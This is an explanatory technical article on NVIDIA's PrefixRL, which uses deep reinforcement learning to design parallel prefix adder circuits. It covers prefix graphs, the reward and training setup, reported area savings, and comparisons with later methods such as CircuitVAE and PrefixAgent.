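# PrefixRL: NVIDIA's reinforcement learning method for designing arithmetic circuits, and its use in the H100 GPU

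## Binary adders and the trade-off between area and delay

PrefixRL is a method for designing the small circuits that do arithmetic inside computer chips. It applies to parallel prefix circuits, a class that includes fast binary adders, incrementers and priority encoders, and uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Rajarshi Roy, Jonathan Raiman, Bryan Catanzaro and six colleagues at NVIDIA, the American maker of graphics processors (GPUs), presented *PrefixRL* at the Design Automation Conference in San Francisco in December 2021. The paper, which they posted online on 14 May 2022, reports 64-bit adders with up to 30.2% less area than earlier designs at the same delay. On 8 July 2022, NVIDIA reported in a blog post, *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that its Hopper GPU architecture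 has nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

Engineers had fast adder designs decades before PrefixRL. There was still room for improvement because there are so many ways to compute the carry, the digit that moves from one column of a sum to the next.

### Why carries make addition slow

In schoolbook addition, the columns are added from right to left, and any column may carry a 1 into the next. The leftmost digit of the answer can therefore depend on every column to its right. A ripple-carry adder follows the same procedure one column at a time, using logic gates (elementary circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR), so its delay grows in proportion to the number of bits. *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders* (Brent and Kung, 1982) gives the delay for adding two n-bit numbers this way as 2n − 1 gate steps, compared with 4 log₂ n for its own parallel design. At 64 bits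 that is 127 steps against 24, but at 8 bits it is 15 against 12, so the parallel design's extra complexity is worthwhile mainly at larger widths.

The trick behind every fast adder is to separate what a column can settle alone from what depends on its neighbours. For column i, with input bits aᵢ and bᵢ, the circuit first computes two signals:

- generate: gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ
- propagate: pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ (1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1)

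If g is 1, the column produces a carry whatever arrives from the right. If p is 1, it produces a carry only when one arrives. The carry out of column i is then cᵢ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ₋₁), and the sum bit is sᵢ = pᵢ XOR cᵢ₋₁. Take 0111 + 0001, which is 7 + 1:

| Column | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| carry out | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
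| sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Column 0 generates a carry, columns 1 and 2 pass it along, and column 3 absorbs it, so the sum is 1000, or 8. Only the carry row is slow, because the rows for g and p take one step for all columns at once.

To speed that row up, Brent and Kung treated a block of adjacent columns as if it were one column with its own generate and propagate signals. Two neighbouring blocks merge by the rule

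(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g OR (p AND g′), p AND p′)

where the unprimed pair belongs to the block on the left. The merged block generates a carry if its left part does, or if its right part does and the left part passes it on. It propagates a carry only if both parts do. The carry out of column i is the generate signal of the block that runs from column i down to column 0.

### Prefix graphs

Brent and Kung proved that this rule is associative, which means the columns can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays fixed. In the example, one way to find the carry out of column 3 is to merge one column at a time. Columns 1 and 0 merge to (0, 1) ∘ (1, 0) = (1, 0), merging in column 2 gives (1, 0) again, and merging in column 3 gives (0, 0), so no carry leaves the adder. Another way is to merge columns 3 and 2 to (0, 0) ∘ (0, 1) = (0, 0), then join that block to the (1, 0) from columns 1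 and 0, which also gives (0, 0). In the second way, the first two merges can happen at the same time.

A prefix graph records such a choice of brackets for every column at once. The node (i, j) covers columns i down to j. The inputs are the single columns (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and a 4-bit adder needs the outputs (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0). The ripple-carry graph has only those three combining nodes, each built on the one before. Its depth, which is the number of combining steps in the longest chain, is therefore 3. Adding the node (3,2) gives a graph with four combining nodes and depth 2.

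Each combining node merges the results of two parent nodes. The upper parent covers the left part of the node's block, and the lower parent covers the rest. By convention, the upper parent is the largest block in the graph that starts at the same leftmost column and is smaller than the node's own. In the ripple-carry graph, (3,0) has the upper parent (3,3) and the lower parent (2,0). Once (3,2) is added, it becomes the upper parent of (3,0), and (1,0) becomes the lower parent. The upper parent determines which lower parent is required, and a graph that lacks it is illegal. A list of nodes is therefore enough to specify the whole graph.

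Reducing a prefix graph's depth takes more nodes, and for moderately deep graphs the trade-off is known to be one node per level. Subhendu Roy, Choudhury and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Optimal Performance-Area Trade-Off in Adders*, cite Snir's lower bound of 2n − 2 on the number of combining nodes plus the depth for an n-bit graph. Both 4-bit graphs meet it exactly, one with 3 nodes and depth 3, the other with 4 nodes and depth 2. A 32-bit graph of depth 6 can also meet it, with 56 nodes. Reducing the depth to 5, the minimum for 32 bits, takes more than one extra node.

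*PrefixRL*, by Rajarshi Roy and colleagues, gives the number of possible graphs for N bits as O(2^(N²)), with an upper bound of 2^465 for 32 bits. The input and output nodes are always present, which leaves 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 optional nodes, each present or absent. This 140-digit bound is somewhat too high because it includes illegal graphs. (NVIDIA's blog post prints the growth rate as O(2^n^n), apparently a slip; *CircuitVAE*, a later NVIDIA paper by Song, Swope and colleagues (2024), also gives the N² form.) Subhendu Roy and colleagues count 332,972,640 graphs for 8 bits, compared with about two million under the node-by-node bound, because they multiply together the number of bracketings of each output. By either count, there are too many graphs to try them all at 32 or 64 bits.

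### The classical adders

For decades, designers chose adders from a short list of regular patterns. *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two* (Held and Spirkl, 2015) lists the depth, size and fan-out of the main ones.

Sklansky's 1960 design splits the columns in half, solves both halves in parallel, and then merges the result of the lower half into every column of the upper half. It reaches the minimum depth, log₂ n, with ½ n log₂ n nodes, or five levels and 80 nodes for 32 bits. Its drawback is that fanout, the number of later gates one output has to drive, reaches ½ n + 1, or 17 for 32 bits. A gate with that much load is slow, and physical design has to insert repeaters, gates that only copy the signal, which add delay not counted in the graph's depth.

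Kogge and Stone published their adder in 1973. Every column merges with the block that ends 1 place to its right at the first level, 2 places at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. This keeps depth at the minimum and fanout at two, but it needs nearly n log₂ n nodes, and many wires at the last level run across half the width of the adder. The Brent-Kung adder uses fewer nodes and wires. Its merges first narrow to a single result, as in a knockout tournament, then spread back out to fill in the missing columns. The node count grows only in proportion to n and fanout stays at two, but the adder is almost twice as deep, with seven levels for 16 bits where Sklansky and Kogge-Stone need four. Hybrids such as Han-Carlson fall in between.

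All these patterns are regular partly for a reason that no longer applies. Brent and Kung said outright that they would not trade regularity for efficiency, since a repeated layout was cheaper to design and build. *Cross-layer Optimization for High Speed Adders* (Ma, Roy and colleagues, 2018) points out that regularity made layout by hand easier, but EDA tools now do the layout. The program described in the paper generated less regular 64-bit graphs at the minimum depth of six. These needed 244 nodes with fanout capped at 4, 191 with a cap of 16, and 185 with a cap of 32, which is seven fewer than Sklansky's pattern uses. So even on paper, the classical adders are only a few of many possible designs, and not always the best ones.

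### From graph to finished circuit

Nodes and levels matter to a chip designer only because they approximate a circuit's area and delay. Area is the chip surface the circuit occupies, and delay is the time a signal takes along the slowest path. Power also matters, but NVIDIA's researchers found that it correlates closely with area for these circuits and left it out of their objective.

Reducing an adder's delay usually increases its area, so there is rarely a single best design. One design dominates another if it is at least as good in both area and delay and better in at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other design dominates, which for adders amounts to the smallest available circuit at each delay. *From Generation to Discovery* (2026) reports a 32-bit adder, found by its search program, with a delay of 0.302 nanoseconds and an area of 373 square micrometres.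 This adder is 17% faster and 18% smaller than the Kogge-Stone adder in the same test, so it dominates Kogge-Stone, which was therefore not on the frontier in that test.

To find a prefix graph's area and delay, a generator program first translates each node into gates from a cell library, the catalogue of ready-made gates for one manufacturing process. Physical synthesis then adjusts the circuit to meet a timing target. It swaps gates for larger, stronger versions, duplicates overloaded ones, inserts buffers to drive long wires or heavy loads, and estimates or lays out the wiring. Tighter targets produce faster but larger circuits, so a single graph yields a range of area and delay values. The same graph can also rank differently in another cell library. Song and colleagues observe that adders that minimise depth often do poorly in practice, because manufacturing technology changes and each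 adder on a real chip faces its own constraints.

Ma and colleagues tested how well graph measures predict the area, power and delay of finished adders. They put 64-bit adders, all of depth six, through commercial synthesis, placement and routing with a 32-nanometre library, and compared graphs that had many nodes and low fanout with graphs that had few nodes and high fanout. Graphs with more nodes tended to use more power, though some used less than graphs from the other group. Delay varied widely within both groups. A simple linear model that used node count, maximum fanout and two tool settings predicted area and power well (R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but failed on delay. Depth could not improve the prediction, since it was the same for every graph. The common complaint that graph measures are misleading therefore applies mostly to delay.

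Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AXON*, found a similar pattern one stage later in the design process. They generated many gate-level versions of 32-bit adders with the same node count, varying only how the circuit computes its propagate signals and where it places inverters, the gates that flip a bit. The largest version had 6% more area than the smallest, while the slowest had 56% more delay than the fastest. The delays come from a simplified formula applied before layout, so the 56% is rough, and a good synthesis tool would avoid the worst versions. Rajarshi Roy and colleagues report a problem that affects search programs more directly: graphs that were better on node count and fanout were worse after synthesis.

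### Earlier ways of searching

Several groups had searched the space of prefix graphs by computer before PrefixRL. Subhendu Roy and colleagues used pruned exhaustive search, which builds every (n + 1)-bit graph from the n-bit ones and discards unpromising candidates along the way. Even with pruning, according to Ma and colleagues, the method ran out of memory on a machine with 72 gigabytes for 64-bit adders with fanout limits such as 8 or 12. Moto and a co-author tried simulated annealing, which makes random changes to one graph. To avoid getting stuck early, it accepts some changes that make the graph worse, but does so less often as the search goes on.

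Ma and colleagues used machine learning to prune candidate adders because evaluation had become the bottleneck. Running 7,000 adders through the full set of design tools took around 700 hours, or six minutes each, and their generator produced hundreds of thousands of graphs. They trained a model on a small sample of finished circuits and used it to predict area, power and delay for the rest. Among the candidates not already ruled out, they sent only those with the most uncertain predictions to the tools. This brought real circuit measurements into the search, but the search was still limited to graphs that the generator had produced. The generator kept to minimum depth and followed some patterns of the regular adders. In the first level, it merged only fixed pairs of neighbouring columns, which excludes Kogge-Stone. PrefixRL's learning agent is not limited to a pre-generated set, because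 it adds and removes nodes itself, and its reward is based on the area and delay of the synthesised circuit.

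## How PrefixRL learns to design an adder

PrefixRL treats adder design as a single-player game. The player, called the agent, is a program that picks its moves with a neural network. Each move adds or removes one node, and the reward is the resulting improvement in area and delay. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in March 2026 that the program approaches the problem "like it was an Atari video game", according to PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI*. The comparison is close because PrefixRL uses a variant of the algorithm that first reached human-level scores on many Atari games.

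That algorithm, deep Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses the best actions from then on. Each later reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step it is delayed. With the true Q-values, an agent would only need to pick the action with the highest one. In practice, it starts with poor estimates, tries actions, and uses the rewards to correct the estimates. There are far too many prefix graphs to store their Q-values in a table, so a neural network, the Q-network, estimates them.

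### Adding and deleting nodes

Rajarshi Roy and colleagues represent an N-bit graph as an N × N grid in which row i, column j stands for the node (i, j). The inputs lie on the diagonal and the outputs in column 0. Half the grid stays empty because j never exceeds i. An action adds or deletes a node that is neither an input nor an output. There are 6 such possible nodes for a 5-bit adder, 465 for 32 bits and 1,953 for 64 bits.

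A single change can break a graph, since every node needs its lower parent. The environment, the program that applies the agent's moves, therefore repairs the graph after each action, a step called legalization. Take the 5-bit ripple-carry graph, which has four combining nodes, (1,0) to (4,0), and a depth of 4. Suppose the agent adds (4,2). Its upper parent is the input (4,4), so its lower parent has to be (3,2), which is missing. Legalization inserts it:

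| Row i | j = 0 | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | input | | | | |
| 1 | output | input | | | |
| 2 | output | – | input | | |
| 3 | output | – | inserted by legalization | input | |
| 4 | output | – | added by the agent | – | input |

The parents of (3,2) are the inputs (3,3) and (2,2), so the repair ends there. Two outputs also get new parents. Output (4,0) now merges (4,2) with (1,0), and output (3,0) now merges (3,2) with (1,0). The result has six combining nodes and a depth of 3.

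If the agent now deleted (3,2), legalization would immediately add it back, because (4,2) depends on it. The environment therefore lets the agent delete a node only if it is not the lower parent of any other node, so the agent has to delete (4,2) before it can delete (3,2).

Legalization ensures that every graph the agent reaches is a correct adder, so the reward does not need to penalise wrong sums. CircuitVAE, by Song and colleagues, also uses the grid and legalization, but it generates whole graphs instead of editing them.

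Each episode, or round of the game, starts from a ripple-carry or a Sklansky graph. NVIDIA describes the agents as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The network does train without examples of good adders or design rules, but an episode that starts from Sklansky starts from a strong human design. The starting point also affects how fast the agent learns. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Pareto Reset for Prefix Adder Design*, Song, Roy and colleagues (2022) restarted episodes from the best designs found so far and from others near them. They reached comparable quality with 20% of the samples needed by their baseline, which used fixed weights on area and delay.

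### Two rewards and a weight

The reward for moving from graph sₜ to graph sₜ₊₁ has two parts:

rₜ = [area(sₜ) − area(sₜ₊₁), delay(sₜ) − delay(sₜ₊₁)]

A positive reward means the circuit improved. Without discounting, the rewards in an episode would add up to the difference between the first and last circuits, regardless of the steps between them.

Suppose that adding (4,2) raises the area from 40 to 46 square micrometres and cuts the delay from 0.20 to 0.17 nanoseconds (made-up figures). The reward is [−6, +0.03]. The units make the area term look much larger, so the two numbers need rescaling before they can be compared. CircuitVAE (Song et al.) divides area by 100 and multiplies delay by 10, which would make this reward [−0.06, +0.30]. With equal weights, the combined reward is +0.12. With a weight of 0.9 on area and 0.1 on delay, it is −0.024, and the agent should avoid the move unless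 it leads to something better.

PrefixRL does not blend the two parts before learning. Its network predicts Q_area and Q_delay separately for each action, and the weights come in only when the agent chooses. It takes the action with the highest value of

w_area · Q_area(s, a) + w_delay · Q_delay(s, a)

where the two weights add up to 1. NVIDIA gives a simple reason for the separation: area and delay are separately observable during training. Each step therefore corrects two predictions, and the network does not have to work out which of the two caused a change in a blended score. The technique goes back to Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who called it scalarised deep Q-learning. They tried it on small problems, such as steering a submarine towards treasures that were worth more the further away they lay, with a penalty for each step.

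Each weight needs its own network, even though the weight is used only when the agent chooses a move. This is because Q_area predicts the area the agent will save if it keeps choosing moves by the same weight. With a different weight, the agent would make different moves later, and the predictions would be wrong. Rajarshi Roy and colleagues therefore trained fifteen agents, each with a different weight between 0.10 and 0.99. The more weight an agent puts on area, the smaller and slower the adders it finds. Together, the agents' designs form a frontier of trade-offs between area and speed.

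This is a wasteful way to get a frontier. *A Hierarchical Adaptive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multiplier Circuit Design* (2024) points out that *PrefixRL* and similar methods train many individual agents on related problems, which strictly limits how much knowledge the agents can share. Mossalam and colleagues had already found a partial remedy: they started each new network from the trained network with the nearest weight and reset only its last layer to random values, which gave much better results than starting afresh. They also used the results so far to choose the next weight, whereas PrefixRL's weights were fixed in advance.

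Weighted sums have a second drawback, which training more agents would not fix. Suppose three adders have rescaled area and delay of (2, 6), (4.5, 4.5) and (6, 2). None dominates another, so all three belong on the frontier. Lower scores are better, and the middle adder scores 4.5 under every weight, while at least one of the other two always scores 4 or lower. No weight makes the middle design the best choice, though an agent might pass through it on the way to another. Mossalam and colleagues avoided this problem in the submarine test by adjusting the treasure values so that every treasure was the best choice under some weight.

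### Correcting the predictions

After each move, the learning algorithm compares the network's prediction with a target that includes the reward actually received. PrefixRL uses the target from van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted to two objectives:

a* = the action a′ that maximises w · Q(sₜ₊₁, a′; θ)

yₜ = rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, a*; θ⁻)

Here Q, r and y each have an area part and a delay part, and w · Q is the weighted sum from before. θ stands for the parameters of the network in training, and θ⁻ for those of the target network, an older copy that the algorithm refreshes only at intervals. The algorithm uses the current network to choose the best next action and the target network to estimate that action's value. It then discounts this estimate and adds the reward just received to get yₜ. Training adjusts θ to bring Q(sₜ, aₜ; θ)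 closer to yₜ.

The earlier move had a reward of [−0.06, +0.30]. If the older copy values the best next action at [0.10, 0.04], PrefixRL's discount factor of 0.75 makes the target [−0.06 + 0.075, 0.30 + 0.03], or [0.015, 0.33]. The area part is slightly positive, although the move made the circuit bigger, because the estimate includes savings from later moves. The agent can therefore learn to choose moves that temporarily worsen area or delay.

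With a discount factor of 0.75, such losses are worthwhile only if gains follow soon. A gain five moves away counts for 24% of its size, and one ten moves away counts for less than 6%.

The second network counters a bias in ordinary deep Q-learning, which uses the same network to choose the next action and to value it, and so tends to pick actions it has overrated. Van Hasselt and colleagues show how the error grows with the number of actions. If m actions are equally good and the estimates are off by random amounts spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. That is a third for two actions and 0.996 for 465, the number of optional nodes in a 32-bit adder. The real errors in PrefixRL will not follow this pattern, but an agent with hundreds of actions to choose from is clearly exposed to the problem. Using one network to choose an action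 and another to value it reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the target network is a copy of the other.

### The network

The Q-network takes the grid as input, much as an image-recognition network takes a picture. The grid has four values for each node, compared with three for each pixel in a colour picture. These values are whether the node is present, whether the agent may delete it, its level in the graph, and its fanout. Level and fanout are the classical graph measures, but the agent gets no reward for improving them.

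The output is also a grid, with values for adding or deleting each node. Both grids have the same shape, so Rajarshi Roy and colleagues could use a fully convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. Each filter combines only neighbouring cells, so the network needs many layers to combine information from distant columns. It has 32 residual blocks with 256 channels each. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train.

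### Measuring the reward

Since one prefix graph yields a range of areas and delays, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues synthesise each graph at four delay targets and interpolate a curve through the results. They then take the point on the curve that is best under the agent's weighting of area against delay. The reward is the difference between the best point for the old graph and the best point for the new one.

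The table shows how this works for one graph, with made-up measurements and CircuitVAE's scaling. Lower scores are better.

| Delay (ns) | Area (µm²) | Score with weight 0.66 on delay | Score with weight 0.20 on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 700 | 5.02 | 6.40 |
| 0.45 | 560 | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| 0.55 | 480 | 5.26 | 4.94 |
| 0.70 | 450 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

Among the measured points, the agent that gives more weight to delay gets the 0.45-nanosecond circuit, and the one that gives more weight to area gets the 0.55-nanosecond circuit. With interpolation, the best point can also fall between two measurements. If all agents used the tightest target instead, the second agent would learn from circuits that the synthesis tool had enlarged to gain speed, which has little weight in that agent's objective.

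### Training in parallel

NVIDIA says synthesis takes about 35 seconds for a 64-bit adder, so a single worker would need about 200 days to evaluate 500,000 designs. PrefixRL avoids this delay because the agent can choose its next action without waiting for the reward. It needs only the current graph, and legalization produces the next one almost immediately.

Raptor, NVIDIA's in-house training platform, runs episodes and synthesis in parallel. Actors, which run copies of the network on GPUs, play through episodes without stopping, while a pool of CPU workers synthesises the graphs the actors have visited. When the measurements for a move come back, Raptor stores the move and its reward in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience. The learner, which trains the network, draws batches from this buffer and sends updated parameters straight to the actors' GPUs. Raptor also caches synthesis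 results, so a graph that comes up again doesn't need to be synthesised again. This must happen often, since all episodes start from the same one or two graphs.

By the time a reward arrives, the network has changed and might no longer make the same move. Long delays would hurt some reinforcement learning methods, which can learn only from the current network's moves. Q-learning can still use old experience because it is off-policy. Its target uses the current estimate of the best next action, whatever the agent did at the time.

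NVIDIA has published two conflicting accounts of how much computation the training took. In the paper, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues report 500,000 training steps in about five days, with 14 GPUs sharing the training and 192 synthesis workers. In the blog post, NVIDIA reports over 32,000 GPU hours for the 64-bit case and 256 CPUs for each GPU. Fourteen GPUs running for five days come to 1,680 GPU hours. If that is the figure for one agent, fifteen agents would take 25,200 GPU hours, still well short of the blog's figure. The CPU counts are further apart, since the paper's 192 workers come to about 14 per GPU. The blog post also includes newer results than the paper, so it may describe a later and larger training run, but NVIDIA doesn't explain the difference in either source.

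Either way, that is a lot of computing for a single type of circuit. Song, Roy and colleagues at NVIDIA called the number of samples that the existing method needed "prohibitively high".

### What the reward leaves out

Area serves as a stand-in for power, which is not part of the reward. The approximation has limits because power also depends on how often signals switch between 0 and 1.

The published reward has no power term and no timing limit that a design either meets or misses, though some later accounts get this wrong. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the agent receives a reward when a design meets its timing constraints while minimising area and power. The article covers the same talk by Dally that PC Gamer quotes, in which he described the goal as an adder that "barely meets timing" and otherwise takes up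 as little space and power as it can. His description fits the way an engineer would use the finished frontier, picking the smallest adder that meets the delay permitted by the chip's clock speed. NVIDIA may have since added power to an internal version, but an offhand remark on stage is weak evidence for that. The company's patent application, *Data Path Circuit Design Using Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Godil and colleagues, 2023), mentions lower power consumption, but as a property of the final design.

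The reward also doesn't account for the circuit around the adder. In the paper's experiments, all input bits arrive together and all output bits are due at the same time. In a real chip, some bits arrive later than others. When an adder completes a multiplication, for instance, the middle columns usually arrive last, so a good design gives those columns the shortest paths and saves area on the rest. An adder that is optimal for simultaneous inputs may be a poor choice in a multiplier.

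PrefixRL could handle this. NVIDIA notes that synthesis during training can include the surrounding logic, so that the agent optimises the adder and that logic together. Song and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in 2024 with CircuitVAE. They recorded when each bit arrived and when each result was due in a complete datapath, the part of a chip that carries and processes numbers, and used those times to design 31-bit adders for it.

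## Measured gains and comparisons with later methods

NVIDIA's three figures for PrefixRL's area savings come from more than one test. The 16% and 30% savings are relative to published adder designs, and were measured using free software and a 45-nanometre cell library. The 25% saving is a later result, relative to a commercial design tool. NVIDIA also ran a test in an 8-nanometre library but gave no percentage for it.

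### Gains over published designs

In *PrefixRL*, Rajarshi Roy and colleagues synthesised every adder at 40 delay targets with OpenPhySyn, an open-source physical synthesis tool, and Nangate45, an open 45-nanometre library. At 32 bits, they compared PrefixRL's adders with the Sklansky, Kogge-Stone and Brent-Kung adders, and with adders from pruned search and simulated annealing. PrefixRL's area-delay frontier dominated all the others. It saved at most 16.0% of the area, at a delay of 0.293 nanoseconds, and only 2 to 8% across most of the delay range.

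At 64 bits, the largest saving was 30.2%, at 0.347 nanoseconds. Savings were 12 to 20% around the bend of the curve, where extra speed starts to require much more area. PrefixRL was compared at this size with the three regular designs and 1,100 adders from the machine-learning method of Ma and colleagues, whose generator kept to minimum depth. The test included no simulated-annealing adders, so it doesn't support the paper's suggestion that the larger savings reflect an ability to handle big problems in a way that simulated annealing cannot. Some of the difference between 16% and 30% may instead come from weaker competition.

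The agents also had an advantage because they had trained with the same tool and library used to evaluate their designs. To test whether the designs would perform well with a different tool and library, the researchers synthesized seven adders from the frontier using a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre industrial library, at 12 delay targets. The PrefixRL adders were smaller and faster than the tool's own adders at every target except the lowest.

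That exception matters because PrefixRL had gained most at tight targets in the open-source test. Its advantage for the fastest circuits probably depended in part on the tool and library used in training. The rest of the result is still impressive because no agent had trained on 8-nanometre circuits.

### Gains over a commercial tool

The 25% figure comes from the July 2022 blog post, in which NVIDIA compared newer 64-bit PrefixRL adders with adders from "a state-of-the-art EDA tool". The best PrefixRL adder had 25% less area than the tool's adder at the same delay. Like the 16% and 30% figures, this is a best case. NVIDIA does not name the tool or the manufacturing process.

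A larger figure appears in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* (Dally, 2023), a talk at a summit of the US defence research agency DARPA. A chart of 64-bit adders in the talk is marked "550ps to 320ps at 51um2", which is 42% less delay at equal area. The annotation does not identify the slower adder, so it is not evidence of a 42% gain over a commercial tool. The chart probably dates from 2021, because the slide also announces the PrefixRL conference talk of 8 December.

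A 42% cut in delay also cannot be compared directly with a 25% cut in area. Suppose one adder design takes 480 square micrometres at a delay of 0.55 nanoseconds or 450 at 0.70, and a rival takes 480 at 0.70. The first design saves 6% in area at equal delay, or 21% in delay at equal area. Where the frontier is nearly flat, a small difference in area corresponds to a large one in delay.

### Training on a formula instead of synthesis

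One experiment in *PrefixRL* helps separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of synthesis feedback. The researchers trained a second set of 32-bit agents on the simple formula that Moto and a co-author had used for simulated annealing. The formula counts each node as one unit of area and assigns it a delay of one unit, plus half a unit for every later node it drives. A computer can evaluate this almost instantly, whereas synthesising a 32-bit adder takes about 17 seconds.

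Measured by the formula, these agents' designs dominated all the published simulated-annealing adders, with 11.7% less area at the lowest delay. The researchers then synthesised the adders. Sklansky and the pruned-search adders had scored worse on the formula, but after synthesis they reached lower delays with less area than either the formula-trained agents' designs or the simulated-annealing ones. The agents trained on synthesis results produced the best circuits.

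The same learning method produced either the best adders in the test or adders worse than a 1960 design, depending on its reward. This is strong evidence for using synthesis results to train the method, but weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, because the researchers never gave another search method the same feedback. They argued that simulated annealing would be far too slow with synthesis because it has to evaluate changes one after another. At 17 seconds each, 100,000 consecutive evaluations would take about 20 days. But a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best designs in a population, can send a whole generation to synthesis at once.

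### CircuitVAE

In 2024, Song and colleagues at NVIDIA compared PrefixRL with a genetic algorithm and their own new method, CircuitVAE, using synthesis feedback for all three. Five of the seven authors had also worked on PrefixRL, which makes it less likely that the PrefixRL baseline was run badly.

CircuitVAE replaces the sequence of moves with a search through a continuous space. It uses a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a prefix graph into a list of numbers, a point in the "latent space", and the decoder turns such a point back into a graph. A third network learns to predict a circuit's cost from its point, and training the three together tends to place circuits of similar cost near each other. Because a point can move by any amount, whereas a graph can change only by whole nodes, the program can follow the slope of the predicted cost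 downhill. An unrestricted search would soon drift away from all known circuits into regions where the predicted costs are far too low, so CircuitVAE starts each search near a good known circuit and penalises points far from the centre of the space, where most known circuits lie. The decoder turns points along the path into graphs, the synthesis tool measures them, and the results become training data for the next round.

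The table gives the median cost of the best 64-bit adders found in five runs of each method. Cost combines area and delay, and lower is better. The last column shows a variant of CircuitVAE that searches the latent space by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose the next point to try.

| Weight on delay | CircuitVAE | Genetic algorithm | PrefixRL | Bayesian variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
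| 0.33 | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| 0.66 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| 0.95 | 3.58 | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3.72 |

The genetic algorithm beat PrefixRL at all three weights, and the middle halves of their results did not overlap at any of them. At a weight of 0.66, CircuitVAE's adder had an area of 572 square micrometres and a delay of 0.360 nanoseconds, compared with 598 and 0.363 for the genetic algorithm and 650 and 0.368 for PrefixRL. The small numerical difference in cost between CircuitVAE and PrefixRL corresponds to 12% less area and slightly less delay. At a weight of 0.95, PrefixRL's adder was 8% smaller than the genetic algorithm's but slower.

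NVIDIA's *Using Generative AI Models in Circuit Design* reports that CircuitVAE was also two to three times faster. NVIDIA says the other two methods, the genetic algorithm and PrefixRL, explore slowly because they search among discrete graphs. That may be why CircuitVAE did better, but it can't explain why the genetic algorithm beat PrefixRL, since both search this way.

A more likely explanation is the limited number of simulations. Each method had fewer than 70,000, whereas PrefixRL's original 64-bit results took 500,000 training steps. A short run puts a Q-learning agent at a disadvantage because its predictions are poor until it has seen many circuits. The comparison also used the original PrefixRL, and NVIDIA's more sample-efficient 2022 version with restarts might have done better. The result does show that PrefixRL is inefficient when synthesis runs are scarce, as they usually are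 for chip designers.

Song and colleagues then tried CircuitVAE on the 31-bit datapath adder from a real chip, using its recorded input and output times. They searched with OpenPhySyn and a proprietary 8-nanometre library, then synthesised the most promising designs with a commercial tool. CircuitVAE's adders dominated both the tool's own adders and the common human designs, including at the shortest delays. This shows that search can beat a commercial tool under realistic timing. Because the test did not include PrefixRL, it does not show whether CircuitVAE's advantage over the tool is larger than PrefixRL's would be.

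### Later methods

The developers of several newer methods claim to beat PrefixRL, although not all of them ran it. Lai, Liu and colleagues, in *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs*, treated adder design as a single-player game, as NVIDIA had, but their agent uses tree search to look ahead through possible moves. Xiao, Putrevu and colleagues (2024), in *PrefixLLM*, had a general-purpose language model write out adders as text. They left PrefixRL out of their comparison because, they said, tree search already outperformed it, and they reported 3.7% fewer nodes than tree search at 16 bits. A later group could not reproduce the method. In their attempts, PrefixLLM kept returning ripple-carry adders or copies of the starting design.

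*PrefixGPT* (Ding, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used PrefixRL as a baseline. It trains a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to build an adder one node at a time, with illegal nodes ruled out. The model first learns from a million random adders and is then tuned with reinforcement learning to reduce area multiplied by delay. For its best design, that product was 7.7% lower than in existing work.

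They argue that PrefixRL's results depend heavily on the starting graph. When they started 32-bit searches from Sklansky, Kogge-Stone, Brent-Kung or a random graph, the results of PrefixRL and tree search varied widely, and some searches found no solution at the required depth. This is a weakness, but the comparison measures circuits by their nodes and levels, which don't predict the delay of finished circuits well. NVIDIA also used two starting graphs.

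The widest comparison is in *PrefixAgent* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), which re-implemented PrefixRL and CircuitVAE and ran them alongside tree search, PrefixGPT and a 2007 algorithm that involves no learning. PrefixAgent itself is a 32-billion-parameter language model that calls design tools and reads their feedback. The table shows the area, in square micrometres, of each method's smallest 64-bit adder that met the delay target, for two patterns of input timing.

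| Method | Lower half of the bits arrives first | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixAgent | 938 | 953 |
| Tree search | 1,045 | 1,075 |
| PrefixGPT | 1,051 | 1,094 |
| CircuitVAE | 1,074 | 1,097 |
| PrefixRL | 1,078 | 1,104 |
| 2007 algorithm | 1,130 | 1,134 |

PrefixAgent's adders are about 13% smaller than PrefixRL's, but in this test PrefixRL had only 5,000 samples for each delay target, 1% of the number in its original 64-bit run. With so few samples, it was only 3 to 5% better than the 2007 algorithm. CircuitVAE's lead over PrefixRL also almost disappeared. CircuitVAE started from 1,000 of PrefixRL's designs and found the smaller adder in six of the eight combinations of width and timing; PrefixRL found the smaller one in the other two.

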